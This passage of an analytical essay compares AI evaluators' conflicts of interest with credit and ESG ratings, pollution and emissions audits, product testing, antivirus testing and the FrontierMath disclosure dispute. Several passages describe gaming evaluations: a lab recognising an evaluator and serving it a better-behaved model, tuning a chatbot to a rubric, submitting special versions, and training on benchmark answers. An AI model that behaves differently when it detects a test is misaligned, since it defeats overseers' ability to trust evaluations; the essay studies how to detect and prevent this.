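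The agency could reasonably defend using judgment, because no model captures everything about a deal. An AI evaluator that sends borderline answers to a human panel could make a similar defense. Griffin and Tang could detect the bias only because they had the output of the agency's model as well as the final rating. An evaluator could allow the same check by publishing its AI judge's original score for each model alongside the score after human review.

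A second study suggests that an analyst's role in a rating agency can affect their judgment, as can the agency's income. *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?* (Griffin and Tang, 2011) compared two departments of one agency. The ratings division, which dealt with new business, made more favourable assumptions than the surveillance department, which monitored deals after the agency had rated them. When the ratings division had been more generous, a later downgrade was more likely. Both departments had the same employer, so the surveillance staff's different duties apparently gave them some protection from commercial pressure.

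Written evidence of wrongdoing was scarce, as one would expect from the research on auditors. The SEC reviewed more than two million emails and found only a few embarrassing ones. In the best known, an analyst wrote that a deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it".

Banks also had free access to the agencies' rating software, so they could predict a deal's rating before asking for it. They could then adjust the deal until it just qualified for the rating they wanted. A lab that rents an evaluator's AI judge has the same advantage.

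The policy institute PPI defends issuer-pays and points out that even in the crisis of 2008, higher-rated mortgage securities and CDOs defaulted less often than lower-rated ones. This is compatible with Griffin and Tang's results, because an agency can rank every security in the right order and still rate them all too highly. The right order did little to help investors who relied on AAA to mean almost no risk. The same grade could also mean very different levels of risk for different kinds of debt. Treasury & Risk's *Big Spenders Rank Higher* (2011) reports that over 30 years, no government with an A rating from Moody's defaulted, but 1.8% of A-rated corporate bonds did, as did 27.2% of A-rated securities backed by mortgages and other loans.

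### Shopping, trust and reputation

A 2009 model by Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp offers one explanation for why ratings failed so badly for complex securities in particular. In the model, every agency is honest, but ratings still end up too high because issuers can ask several agencies and publish only the best rating. Agencies nearly agree about simple assets, so issuers gain little by doing this. As assets become more complex, honest opinions diverge and the best one becomes more misleading. Investors could correct for this if they knew how many ratings the issuer had asked for, but they usually don't. The same problem arises when an AI lab publishes the best of several scores. Political balance is more like a complex asset than a simple one, because evaluators disagree about it widely and in good faith.

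Patrick Bolton, Xavier Freixas and Joel Shapiro (2012) dropped the assumption that agencies are honest and asked when concern for reputation would keep an agency from inflating a rating. Their answer depends on how many investors take ratings at face value. As a simplified example, suppose a false AAA would earn an agency an extra $1 million if every investor believed it, and proportionately less if only some did. If the agency expects to lose $400,000 in future business from being caught, it profits from inflating the rating when more than 40% of investors take it at face value.

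In a boom, inflating ratings becomes profitable with a smaller share of trusting investors, because few borrowers default and a bad rating may go unnoticed for years. If the chance of getting caught halved, the expected loss would be $200,000, and inflating ratings would be profitable even if only 20% of investors trusted them. AI evaluation is in a boom now. Many readers of leaderboards are new to them, and a startup that hopes to sell itself within a few years may care less about its reputation ten years from now.

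Competition has a similar effect in this model, because a rival gives issuers an alternative and reduces the future profits that an agency protects by being honest. Many policymakers had assumed the opposite. Becker and Milbourn tested the effect of competition using the growth of Fitch, which issued fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in the median industry in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Fitch grew faster in some industries than in others, so the researchers could check whether Moody's and S&P behaved differently where competition was stronger.

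They found that ratings rose with Fitch's market share. When that share was 14 percentage points (one standard deviation) higher, about one company in five was rated one notch higher, or one in nine after controlling for each company's finances and other fixed characteristics. Ratings also became less informative. Companies rated below investment grade were 7.7 times as likely as others to default within three years where Fitch had a small share, but only 2.2 times as likely where it had a large share.

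Ratings shopping probably does not explain this result. Moody's and S&P rate essentially every corporate bond sold publicly in the United States, whether or not the issuer pays, so a company can't suppress a low rating by declining to buy it. Becker and Milbourn favour the reputation explanation. But Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, found no relation between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings after accounting for unobserved differences between industries. Becker and Milbourn had anticipated this objection and tried to answer it by predicting Fitch's growth from its 1995 market share alone. The disagreement remains, and the safest conclusion is that competition did not clearly improve ratings.

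Competition may help when the rival is paid by a different kind of customer. Herpfer and Maturana cite a 2014 study by Han Xia, which found that ratings paid for by investors can discipline those paid for by issuers. Two AI evaluators that both depend on labs for revenue might push each other towards leniency, while one that depends on hospitals or banks could embarrass them both.

For CDOs, researchers disagree about whether issuers shopped for lenient agencies or agencies changed their ratings to match their competitors'. *The Credit Rating Crisis* found that tranches rated by only one agency were more likely to be downgraded by January 2008. This fits shopping, because a missing second rating may mean the other agency was stricter. But *Rating Shopping or Catering?* found that AAA tranches rated by both Moody's and S&P were more likely to default than those rated by only one. The two agencies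 often made very different assumptions about a deal and then approved AAA tranches of the same size, which suggests that the stricter agency loosened its standards to match the other. The studies used different samples and measures of failure, and both practices may have occurred. The distinction matters for AI grading because making labs disclose every grade they buy would expose shopping but not an evaluator that had loosened its rubric to match a rival's.

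### Sustainability ratings

Environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings are a closer parallel to grades for judgment or balance. Investors use them to assess how well a company treats the environment, its workers and its shareholders, or how exposed it is to related risks. Some raters charge investors and others charge the companies they rate. A company with a very poor ESG rating may never do anything that proves the rating right or wrong.

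Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon compared six leading sustainability raters in *Aggregate Confusion* (2022) and found that the correlation between two raters' scores averaged 0.54 and ranged from 0.38 to 0.71. The correlation between Moody's and S&P's credit ratings is above 0.9. They then sorted the raters' hundreds of indicators into common categories to find the sources of disagreement.

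Differences in measurement accounted for 56% of the disagreement between ESG raters. For example, two raters may both assess how a company treats its staff, one by counting how many people quit and the other by counting lawsuits. Differences in scope, such as whether to consider lobbying at all, accounted for 38%, and differences in the weight given to each category for only 6%. If AI evaluators resemble ESG raters in this respect, publishing the weights in a rubric would do little to explain why two of them disagree. Readers would need to know how the judge decides whether an answer meets each criterion.

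Berg and his co-authors also found that a rater with a high opinion of a company overall tended to score it well in individual categories. A human or AI judge who likes a chatbot's tone could make the same mistake when grading its fairness.

Raters also compare the same company with different peers. In *Peer Groups Matter*, Kim, Kim and Lee (2026) attribute 30% of the industry-level differences between raters' scores to how raters classify industries and choose peer groups. An online retailer that also rents out computing power might get an average environmental score when compared with other retailers but a poor one when compared with software companies. Peer groups mattered more for companies that disclosed little, because raters then relied more on industry averages.

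*ESG Ratings Management* (Cornaggia and Cornaggia, 2024) found that when a leading rater began to give a criterion more weight, companies' reported performance on it improved within the same month. The paper found no evidence of matching changes in their actual behaviour. AI labs can tune a chatbot to a rubric in much the same way.

### Do clients and relatives get better ESG ratings?

Widespread disagreement makes favouritism hard to prove, but researchers can test for it. Moody's bought the ESG rater Vigeo Eiris in 2019, and S&P acquired RobecoSAM's ESG ratings business soon afterwards. Both raters now belonged to groups that earned fees from many of the companies they graded. Li, Lou and Zhang (2024), in *Do Commercial Ties Influence ESG Ratings?*, found that after the acquisitions the two raters gave higher ratings to their new owners' existing clients.

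According to a summary by the asset manager Mirova, the study compared clients with non-clients and used the consensus of other ESG raters as a benchmark. If clients had really become more responsible, the other raters should have noticed too. Researchers got a good idea of who Moody's and S&P's clients were from the credit ratings the two firms publish. The design does not require knowing a company's true score, so it would also work for grades of balance if evaluators named their customers.

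Income from other services also appears to influence credit ratings. Payment records from India show that an agency that sold a company other services rated that company's debt about 0.3 notches higher than other agencies did, and the gap grew with the payments. Companies that bought these services also defaulted more often than others with the same rating, so their higher ratings were not justified. Forum AI's plan to sell labs both grades and training data creates the same kind of relationship.

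Shared ownership can influence ratings even without a payment. *The Determinants of ESG Ratings* (Tang, Yan and Yao, 2025) examines companies that shared a large institutional investor with an ESG rater. The rater gave these "sister firms" higher scores, while other raters' scores for them did not change. The effect was greater when the investor owned more of the rater. Sister firms that started with high ratings often performed worse later, so the higher scores probably did not reflect strengths that other raters had missed.

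The researchers attribute part of the effect to favourable but unimportant information that reached the rater through the common owner, so the mechanism may be subtler than an investor pressuring an analyst. Their study is the best available evidence on ties like those of Lightspeed and Khosla Ventures, which own stakes in both Arena and labs that it ranks. It makes some favouritism plausible, but Arena's scores come largely from public votes, so its investors have less room to influence them than they would an analyst's opinion.

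An evaluator can also have a stake in its grades because it sells a product based on them. Mirova's *ESG Ratings of ESG Index Providers* summarises research by Agrawal, Liu and colleagues on raters that license stock indexes based on their own ratings. The research found that raters with strong incentives to sell indexes tilted their ratings in ways that favoured the indexes' performance. Arena could eventually face a similar temptation with Max, which sends customers' prompts to the models that Arena's voters like.

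### What American law changed after 2008

Congress tried to make credit ratings less necessary in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which required federal agencies to replace references to ratings in their rules with other measures of risk. This followed Partnoy's argument, and regulators rewrote many rules. But private contracts and investment funds' own policies still refer to ratings, so much of the demand for them remained.

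The law also made it easier to sue the agencies by repealing an exemption that had protected them from liability as experts when issuers quoted their ratings in official offering documents. The agencies responded by refusing to let issuers quote them. Because SEC rules required ratings in the documents for certain asset-backed securities, sales of those securities stalled. SEC staff waived the requirement almost immediately and later extended the waiver indefinitely. A regulator that wants to make evaluators liable for careless grades has to consider whether they will stop publishing grades.

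In May 2010, the Senate approved a bolder plan, an amendment by Al Franken, a Democrat from Minnesota. It would have set up a board to assign an agency to each new structured security, such as a CDO, instead of letting the issuer choose. The issuer would still have paid, but it could no longer have threatened to take its business elsewhere. Issuers could also have bought further ratings.

The final law replaced the board with a study and told the SEC to adopt an assignment system unless it found a better alternative. The SEC published the study in 2012, held a public discussion in 2013 and never created the system. Critics had argued that agencies with guaranteed work would have less reason to do it well, and that investors might think the government had approved an assigned rating. The board could have encouraged good work by assigning more of it to agencies with better records, but judging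 those records would have taken years of defaults. Regulators have tried random assignment with environmental auditors, but nobody knows how it would have worked for CDOs.

The settlements that S&P and Moody's later reached with the Justice Department do not seem to have changed their behaviour much either. Both agencies renewed their promises of impartiality, but Herpfer and Maturana found that the agencies' reluctance to make costly downgrades was largely stable from 2001 to 2016, a period that also includes Dodd-Frank. Their study covers only one kind of loan, so the agencies may have improved elsewhere.

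### The European rules for ESG raters

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/3005* (2024), which has applied since July 2, 2026, requires most commercial ESG raters that operate in the EU to obtain authorisation from ESMA, the EU's financial markets regulator. Existing raters had until early August to say they wished to continue and until November 2 to apply. Small raters can register under lighter temporary rules. ESMA's *Publication or distribution of ESG ratings by third parties* (2026) tells companies that distribute other firms' ratings to check ESMA's public register after November 2.

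The most relevant provision bars a company that issues ESG ratings from also selling consulting, credit ratings or audits. The company may offer investment, banking or insurance services if it keeps them separate from its ratings, and it needs ESMA's approval to run financial benchmarks. ESMA's *Consulting activities to investors or undertakings* (2026) says the consulting ban covers helping clients improve their ESG rating, for example by advising them on disclosures or strategy, but not unrelated services such as tax advice. If a similar rule applied to AI, Forum AI probably could not both grade a lab's chatbot and advise the lab on raising the grade within one company. It is less clear whether selling training data would count as advice.

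The rule has a large gap, however, because it applies to each legal entity rather than to the whole corporate group. Moody's and S&P can therefore each own both a credit rating agency and an ESG rater, and Li and colleagues found favouritism in groups of this kind. More detailed rules, summarised in Linklaters' *EU Commission adopts RTS giving further clarity under the ESG Ratings Regulation* (2026), require separate working environments and require staff to declare regularly that they do no prohibited work. These measures should make it harder to pass instructions to an analyst, but they will help less if the analyst already knows who the group's best clients are.

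Other provisions cover individual analysts, who may not negotiate fees with the companies they rate, hold those companies' shares or rate an employer they left within the past year. They must also wait nine months after rating a company before taking a senior job there. ESMA can order a rater to fix a conflict of interest that comes from its ownership and, as a last resort, to stop issuing ratings. But the law does not generally stop an investor from owning large stakes in both a rater and the companies it rates, the arrangement that Tang and colleagues studied.

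The regulation handles draft reports more strictly than AI evaluators usually do. A rater must give a company at least two working days' notice before its first rating, and the company can ask to see the data and point out factual errors. It may not influence the method or the result. Under these rules, a lab could tell an evaluator that it had tested the wrong version of a model, but not that its definition of balance was unfair. One-sided corrections can still skew the score.

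The EU law forbids ESMA, the European Commission and national governments from interfering with the content of ratings or methodologies, and it describes diversity of methods as good for competition. Raters will therefore continue to disagree, which the EU accepts in order to keep politicians out of the grades. American procurement rules take nearly the opposite approach, because they define neutrality but don't specify who should test for it.

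The regulation exempts some ratings, including those that nonprofits publish free for non-commercial purposes and private ratings that customers order for their own use. A similar exemption for private AI evaluations would cover much of what evaluators sell to labs, and a lab could still collect several private grades and withhold the bad ones. It is too early to tell whether the rules will reduce favouritism, and the Commission does not have to evaluate them until January 2029.

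### How far the comparison goes

Credit ratings can eventually be checked against whether borrowers repay, which the agency does not control. The check is slow, since a bond may last 20 years, and a single default proves little about a rating that only gave odds. But defaults across thousands of bonds allowed researchers to show that AAA had come to mean something different for CDOs. Grades for balance have no such check, because no event like a default will show that an evaluator was wrong to call a chatbot balanced. The evidence from CDOs suggests that bias grows with discretion, and an evaluator of balance has at least as much discretion as a credit rating agency and less risk of being proved wrong.

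Outsiders can check an AI grade much faster than a credit rating. Anyone can put questions to a public chatbot and grade the replies, as the LessWrong replication of the Washington Post's test did. Nobody can check a sustainability rating by rerunning a company's past year to see whether its factories polluted less. An evaluator can also grade a public model without the lab's consent, much as Moody's and S&P rate bonds whose issuers have not paid them for a rating. This limits what a lab can gain by avoiding strict evaluators.

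Outsiders can't retest unreleased models, and retesting is less useful once a lab updates or withdraws the version that was graded. If a second evaluator defines balance differently, the public can be left with two conflicting grades without a way to tell which is right, like an investor with two conflicting ESG ratings. Retesting is most useful for catching an evaluator that departs from its own published rules, as one credit rating agency did when it applied its AA standard to CDO debt it rated AAA.

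AI evaluators also lack the protection that regulation gave the credit rating agencies. In 2011, after their worst failure, the three big agencies still dominated the rating of $43 trillion of debt, partly because investors' and regulators' rules relied on their ratings. No American rule yet requires a lab or its customers to buy a private grade for balance, so an evaluator that lost the public's trust could lose much of its business. But if the government accepted evidence of neutrality only from a short list of approved evaluators, contractors would have to buy from those evaluators whether or not they believed the grades.

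## Lessons from product testing and inspection

From 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat required heavily polluting plants to submit an outside audit every year, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. To test who should hire and pay the auditors, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's regulator to change these rules for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Nobody has run an experiment on who should pay for credit ratings.

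### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Under the old system, an auditor visited a plant three times a year, measured pollutants in its waste water and chimney gases, and reported the readings to the regulator. The rules already barred an audit firm from working for the same plant more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off anyone who filed false readings. But plants could still shop for a lenient auditor. They paid about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

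The researchers made four changes during the two-year experiment. They assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them from a central pool, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees per audit. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how well their readings matched these re-checks. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so average pay stayed the same.

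Re-checking a fifth of the readings is usually enough to catch an auditor who falsifies them often. If each plant had an independent 20% chance of a re-check, an auditor who falsified readings at one plant would have an 80% chance of going undetected, but that chance would fall to about 11% for an auditor who did so at ten plants.

The engineers also re-checked some plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the limit for particles in chimney gases, but the re-checks found that 59% did. The auditors reported readings just below the limit, where they would attract little attention, for 73% of plants, while the re-checks found such readings at only 19%. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed that a plant complied.

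Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more violations at the plants covered by the new one, so the reform changed how auditors behaved and did not simply attract more honest ones. Some false reporting continued. Auditors still placed 39% of plants just below the particle limit, while the re-checks put 14% there.

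The plants responded by cutting average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, or 28% according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by J-PAL, the research network behind the study. Nearly all of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, which the regulator punished most severely. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. The estimated drop also depends partly on a few extremely high readings at plants under the old system, and limiting the influence of the top 1% of readings cuts it roughly in half.

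Duflo and her co-authors applied the four changes as a package because they had too few plants to test each one separately, so their experiment can't show how much random assignment, pooled pay or re-checks would have achieved alone. Some evidence suggests that the accuracy bonus helped, because reported pollution at the plants in the new system jumped when the bonus began, but that comparison was not part of the random design. The changes probably reinforced each other. Without re-checks, auditors could have taken the higher pay and kept inventing readings. A reputation for leniency would still have brought in business if re-checks had been introduced without random assignment.

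Gujarat began assigning auditors at random across the state in 2015, using software that gives neither the regulator nor the auditor a say in the match. Plants pay a fixed price for the audit. India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) has since issued national rules that also require random assignment but leave fees to later guidelines. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that India also needs pooled fees, so that companies do not pay their auditors directly. Governments may thus adopt only random assignment, the easiest of the reforms, and assume that it will have the same effect as the full package.

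The re-checks would be the hardest part to copy in AI evaluation. Experts who regrade the same political answer often give it different scores, whereas engineers who sample the same chimney should get similar numbers. A bonus for matching the re-check could therefore reward evaluators for sharing the checker's politics.

### Emissions tests in New York

Car owners in New York State can choose which private garage does their compulsory emissions test. The state fixes the price, but garages can still compete for customers by making the test easier to pass. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, examined 28 million tests at 11,423 garages from 2007 to 2010 to see whether competition made garages more lenient.

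A garage's pass rate was higher by less than a tenth of a percentage point for each additional competitor within 0.2 miles. Because only 7% of cars failed, this amounts to passing about one in every hundred cars that should have failed. The first competitor had about three times this effect.

Pass rates might differ between crowded and isolated areas for reasons other than leniency, such as the kinds of cars people drive, so the researchers adjusted for each car's model, age and mileage. They also looked for patterns that only leniency would explain. Garages that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, and so had no customers to lose, did not become more lenient when they had more neighbours. The effect also appeared almost entirely in cars built before 2001, whose faults were easier to hide. Mechanics can hide a fault by erasing the car's stored error codes, but this also resets some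 of its internal checks, and the rules allowed older cars to take the test with two of these checks incomplete and newer cars with only one. The evidence is persuasive, although the researchers did not catch individual mechanics cheating.

The test brought in only $11 or $27, depending on the area. Repairs were worth far more, over $2,200 a year for one popular car, and owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return for the next year's test. New garages, which most needed customers, responded to competition about four times as strongly as established ones. An evaluator that hopes to sell training data to a lab is in a similar position to a garage that hopes to sell repairs.

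The difference between older and newer cars suggests that making a test harder to manipulate would help. An evaluator can fix its questions, settings and pass mark before it sees any answers, although grading will still take judgment. The comparison with garages has limits, because drivers just want the certificate, while labs also buy private reports to find faults. Competition is therefore more likely to corrupt the grades labs advertise than the reports they keep private.

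### Consumer Reports

Consumer Reports, an American nonprofit founded in 1936, anonymously buys the products it tests, including about 50 cars a year, from ordinary shops and dealers. A manufacturer therefore can't send it a specially prepared sample. The organisation refuses advertising and free products, and gets its income mainly from subscriptions and donations. It also earns commissions when readers buy through retailer links on its website. It says these do not affect its ratings, but they give it a small financial interest in readers buying something.

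This independence is expensive. Consumer Reports has its own laboratories and a car test track, and its testing has cost more than $20 million a year. Millions of people pay for the results, even though any of them could share a rating with a friend who hasn't paid.

Buying products anonymously also doesn't guarantee a good test. In January 2007, Consumer Reports announced that most of the infant car seats it had tested performed disastrously in side collisions at 38 miles an hour. Government engineers found that the outside laboratory had simulated collisions at about 70 miles an hour, and Consumer Reports withdrew the article within two weeks. The error occurred because the organisation had failed to check its contractor's work, not because anyone had paid for a bad result. Readers who trusted its independence had little reason to doubt the results.

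Consumer Reports' dispute with the carmaker Suzuki was more about judgment. In 1988, Consumer Reports rated the Suzuki Samurai "not acceptable" because it tipped up in a test of sudden turns. Suzuki sued in 1996, alleging that after the car passed the usual course, the testers changed the course to make it fail. Consumer Reports replied that it had changed the course to reproduce a staff member's accident in the car. The two sides settled in 2004 without a payment or a retraction. An evaluator with no financial stake can still want a dramatic result, and a small evaluator might not survive eight years in court even if its rating was right.

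Anonymous purchases would be much cheaper for AI models than for cars. At two cents an answer, 3,000 answers would cost $60. Grading them would cost $50,000 if an expert charged $100 an hour and spent ten minutes on each, and the evaluator would have to pay that again for each new model. It might also struggle to find subscribers. People will pay for advice before spending $1,000 on a refrigerator, but many use chatbots for free and can try another one in seconds.

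### Energy Star's imaginary products

Energy Star is an American government label for products that use less energy than comparable ones. In 2008, Consumer Reports criticised it for weak standards, outdated tests and its reliance on manufacturers to report each other's cheating. For *Energy Star Program* (2010), the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, set up four fake companies and submitted 20 imaginary products with invented energy figures. The programme approved 15, rejected two and had not answered on the other three when the investigation ended.

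One approved product was a petrol-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator, which the application described as "surprisingly quiet". Another was a room air cleaner, shown on the fake company's website as a space heater with a feather duster stuck to it. Officials approved a computer monitor within 30 minutes. When they noticed that a dehumidifier was claimed to be 20% more efficient than any similar product on their list, they emailed the company to confirm the figure and accepted its word.

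The two agencies that ran Energy Star did not depend on fees from the manufacturers, so pressure to please paying customers is a poor explanation for these approvals. The agencies mostly checked whether the numbers on a form met the standard, without verifying them. An automated system handled some applications and alerted staff only to unusual figures, which is how the petrol-powered clock was approved. Only four of the 20 products needed confirmation from an independent tester. Officials contacted the tester or insisted on its certification for two of those four, and those were the two products they rejected.

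Officials told GAO that they also tested some products already on sale and that competitors reported false claims. GAO did not examine how well these checks worked. Real companies tried to buy from two of GAO's fake companies before any such check took place, which showed that the label already had commercial value.

Wendt reported in *Energy Star Beefs Up Requirements and Enforcement* that Energy Star responded by tightening its rules. From 2011, manufacturers had to have products tested in a recognised laboratory and certified by an outside body before using the label. This closed the gap that GAO had exploited, but manufacturers now paid the certifiers, so the programme accepted a conflict of interest in exchange for real tests. American agencies that accept vendors' own bias results face a similar choice. Someone could also use GAO's method to test AI evaluators, by submitting a chatbot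 deliberately trained to be one-sided and seeing whether it gets a good grade. However, the evaluator might defend a good grade as a reasonable difference of opinion, which nobody could do for the alarm clock.

### What TÜV Rheinland checked

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. French authorities discovered the fraud in 2010. Until then, the implants had carried the European safety mark with the help of certificates from TÜV Rheinland, a German inspection company that PIP had chosen and paid.

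According to DW's *German TÜV 'not at fault' for faulty implants* (2015), TÜV Rheinland said in its defence that it had agreed only to inspect the manufacturing process, not to test the implants. PIP knew when to expect inspectors and hid the industrial gel. Many patients and surgeons would have assumed that a certificate meant somebody had examined what was inside the implant.

A German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, argued that TÜV Rheinland could have detected the fraud from PIP's delivery notes and invoices, according to Brick Court Chambers, a group of British barristers. For example, a company that makes 10,000 implants containing 300 grams of gel each needs three tonnes of gel, so an inspector who found invoices for only one tonne would know that something was wrong.

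The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in 2017 that inspection bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, examine devices or read a manufacturer's business records. But they had to act if they had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. French courts disagreed over whether TÜV Rheinland was liable. A court in Toulon held it liable in 2013, and an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reversed that decision in 2015. France's highest court then overturned the reversal, ruling that vigilance was an obligation, according to the Jersey Evening Post.

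In February 2021, in a related case, the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence (2021) became the first appeal court to hold TÜV Rheinland liable. DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021) reports that the judges thought the company should have noticed the "obvious discrepancy" between how much approved gel PIP bought and how many implants it made. They awarded each plaintiff €3,000. Two years later, the same court awarded 13 women an average of €16,555 each, according to Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023).

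An AI certificate can mislead in the same way. If a company holds one for how it manages AI risks, customers might assume that someone has tested its chatbot's answers for balance. The certifier can avoid this by stating prominently what it did not check. But the company paying for the certificate has little reason to want such a warning, and a broader inspection would cost it more. European rules for medical devices now require surprise inspections at least every five years, but even yearly ones would be too infrequent for a chatbot that changes every few weeks.

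### Antivirus testing

Antivirus testing is the closest technical parallel to AI evaluation. Testers run security software against recent samples of malicious programs and count how many it stops. The software's vendors often pay for the tests and advertise good results. They also update their products constantly. Many products send suspicious files to the vendor's servers for analysis, so running a test may reveal the tester's secret samples to the vendor. Similarly, an AI lab that hosts its own model receives every question an evaluator asks the model.

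Vendors have also sent testers unusually good versions of their products. In 2015, three leading testers, AV-Comparatives, AV-TEST and Virus Bulletin, accused the Chinese vendor Qihoo 360 of doing this. The version it submitted relied on a detection engine licensed from Bitdefender, but the version most of its customers had switched that engine off by default and used Qihoo's own. The testers withdrew Qihoo's awards for that year. Qihoo replied that customers could switch the Bitdefender engine on. Meta gave a similar answer in 2025 about an experimental version of Llama 4 it had entered on LMArena.

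The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), whose members include both vendors and testers, adopted a voluntary standard in 2018 to make such disputes less common. A tester that follows the standard publishes its test plan in advance, notifies the vendors whose products it will test, discloses conflicts of interest and lets vendors comment on the results. Vendors can also check that the tester has set up their product properly. The standard covers how to run and report a test, not which product is best.

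A dispute between the tester NSS Labs and the vendor CrowdStrike shows why vendors want these rights. In 2017, CrowdStrike tried to stop NSS Labs from publishing a poor result, arguing that the test was flawed and that NSS Labs had obtained the software improperly through a reseller. A judge refused to block publication. Two years later, the companies settled, and NSS Labs conceded that it had not configured the product properly and that the results were inaccurate. A concession made to end a lawsuit is imperfect evidence, but it suggests that CrowdStrike had some grounds for complaint. An evaluator that buys access to a chatbot anonymously could make a similar mistake, such as using the wrong settings.

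NSS Labs saw the AMTSO standard as a threat to independent testing. In September 2018, it sued AMTSO and the vendors CrowdStrike, Symantec and ESET under US antitrust law. It alleged that the vendors had agreed to boycott testers that did not follow the standard, and that some vendors' licences banned customers from testing their products without permission. AMTSO denied this and said that the standard was voluntary. NSS Labs dropped the case in 2019 without a verdict on whether the defendants had conspired. It closed in 2020, blaming the pandemic.

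AI evaluators could adopt much of the AMTSO standard. If every test report named the exact version of the model, its settings and who had paid for the test, labs would find it harder to pass off a tuned version as the ordinary one. But the labs would probably want to help write the standard, and they could then refuse to work with evaluators who rejected it. Shared procedures would also resolve fewer disagreements than they do in antivirus testing, because antivirus testers can usually establish whether a program is malicious, while AI evaluators would still define balance differently.

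### Products that change or recognise the tester

Unlike a car seat, a product connected to the internet can change after a test. In May 2018, Consumer Reports declined to recommend Tesla's Model 3 because the car took 152 feet to stop from 60 miles an hour. Tesla sent new software to its cars within days, and the Model 3 stopped in 133 feet in a second test. The update helped drivers, but a company could just as easily make a product worse after a test. An AI lab can change a chatbot's political answers for everyone by editing the system prompt, without renaming the chatbot or telling the evaluator.

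A product can also behave differently during a test. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* recounts how Volkswagen installed software in its diesel cars that could detect an emissions test and change how the cars ran. American researchers exposed the difference by measuring the cars' exhaust on ordinary roads, where some emitted up to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. GAO's report on Energy Star mentions a milder version, in which manufacturers could use computer controls to manipulate energy test results.

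An AI lab could recognise an evaluator by its account, its payment details or questions it had used before, and send those requests to a more carefully balanced version of the model. To detect this, the evaluator could ask the same kinds of questions through its own account and through anonymous ones. If the chatbot gave balanced answers 90% of the time to the known account and 85% of the time to the others, the evaluator would need about 680 answers from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would also have to word its questions as ordinary users do, because the lab could still recognise questions that look like a test.

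## Disclosure rules and what they miss

Disclosing who paid for a grade costs much less than buying products anonymously or re-checking measurements, because the evaluator publishes facts it already has. Readers then decide how far to trust the result. A dispute over a mathematics benchmark showed what can happen when an evaluator leaves those facts out.

### The FrontierMath episode

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI built with dozens of mathematicians. Epoch announced it in November 2024, when the leading models could solve fewer than 2% of the problems. On December 20, OpenAI said its new model, o3, had solved about 25%. The same day, Epoch updated its paper on the benchmark to thank OpenAI for its support, which earlier versions had not mentioned.

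In January 2025, a post on LessWrong said that mathematicians who wrote the problems had not been told about OpenAI's funding. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, replied that Epoch had made a mistake. Its contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, and only a verbal agreement kept it from training models on them.

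Because the problems have answer keys, OpenAI could not have benefited from lenient marking. But a lab that has the solutions could train a model on them, or use the problems to choose between versions of a model. There is no public evidence that OpenAI trained on them. People who read about the 25% score in December didn't know that OpenAI had the problems, so they had no reason to ask whether it had trained on them.

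Epoch later explained that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and that Epoch would withhold the solutions to 50 of them from OpenAI as a check. With 50 problems, luck typically moves a score of 25% by about six points, so this check could expose heavy training on the answers but not a small advantage. The public version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025. That doesn't show that OpenAI cheated, since the public model differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December, OpenAI may have used more computing power in its test, and the set of problems had changed.

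Epoch also promised to give future contributors clearer information about funding and access from the start. To keep such a promise, an evaluator has to refuse secrecy clauses when it negotiates a contract. Otherwise, it may give up the right to explain its results before it publishes them.

### What a reader needs to know

Readers of the FrontierMath score needed to know who had paid for the benchmark and who had access to its questions. Readers of a grade for balance or judgment need to know more, including who paid for the grade and what share of the evaluator's revenue comes from the companies it grades. They also need to know which of the evaluator's investors own stakes in labs, and whether it sells training data or advice to the companies it grades.

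Free access to models or computing power is a subtler kind of support. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) examined 12 African evaluation projects. They treated a grant as under the evaluator's control, but a company's computing credits as only partly so, because the company can withdraw them. In their sample, evaluators who designed a test but didn't control the resources it ran on were at most partly independent. The sample is small, but a startup that relies on a lab for early access to models is in a similar position.

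The last two items are whether the lab could review, edit or block the report, and how many results went unpublished. Knowing that number would let a reader discount a score that a lab had picked as the best of several.

*Audit Cards* (2025) proposes a similar checklist, based on a survey of 28 earlier works on AI evaluation. It covers the auditor's identity and resources, the scope and methods of the evaluation, the integrity of the process, and how others reviewed the work. The paper suggests adding this information to the model documents that labs already publish, where buyers are more likely to see it than on an evaluator's website.

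### The AEF-1 standard

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of 12 research organisations, has turned many of these questions into a standard called AEF-1, whose first version dates from December 2025. The standard applies to individual evaluations, so an evaluator can meet it for one report and not the next.

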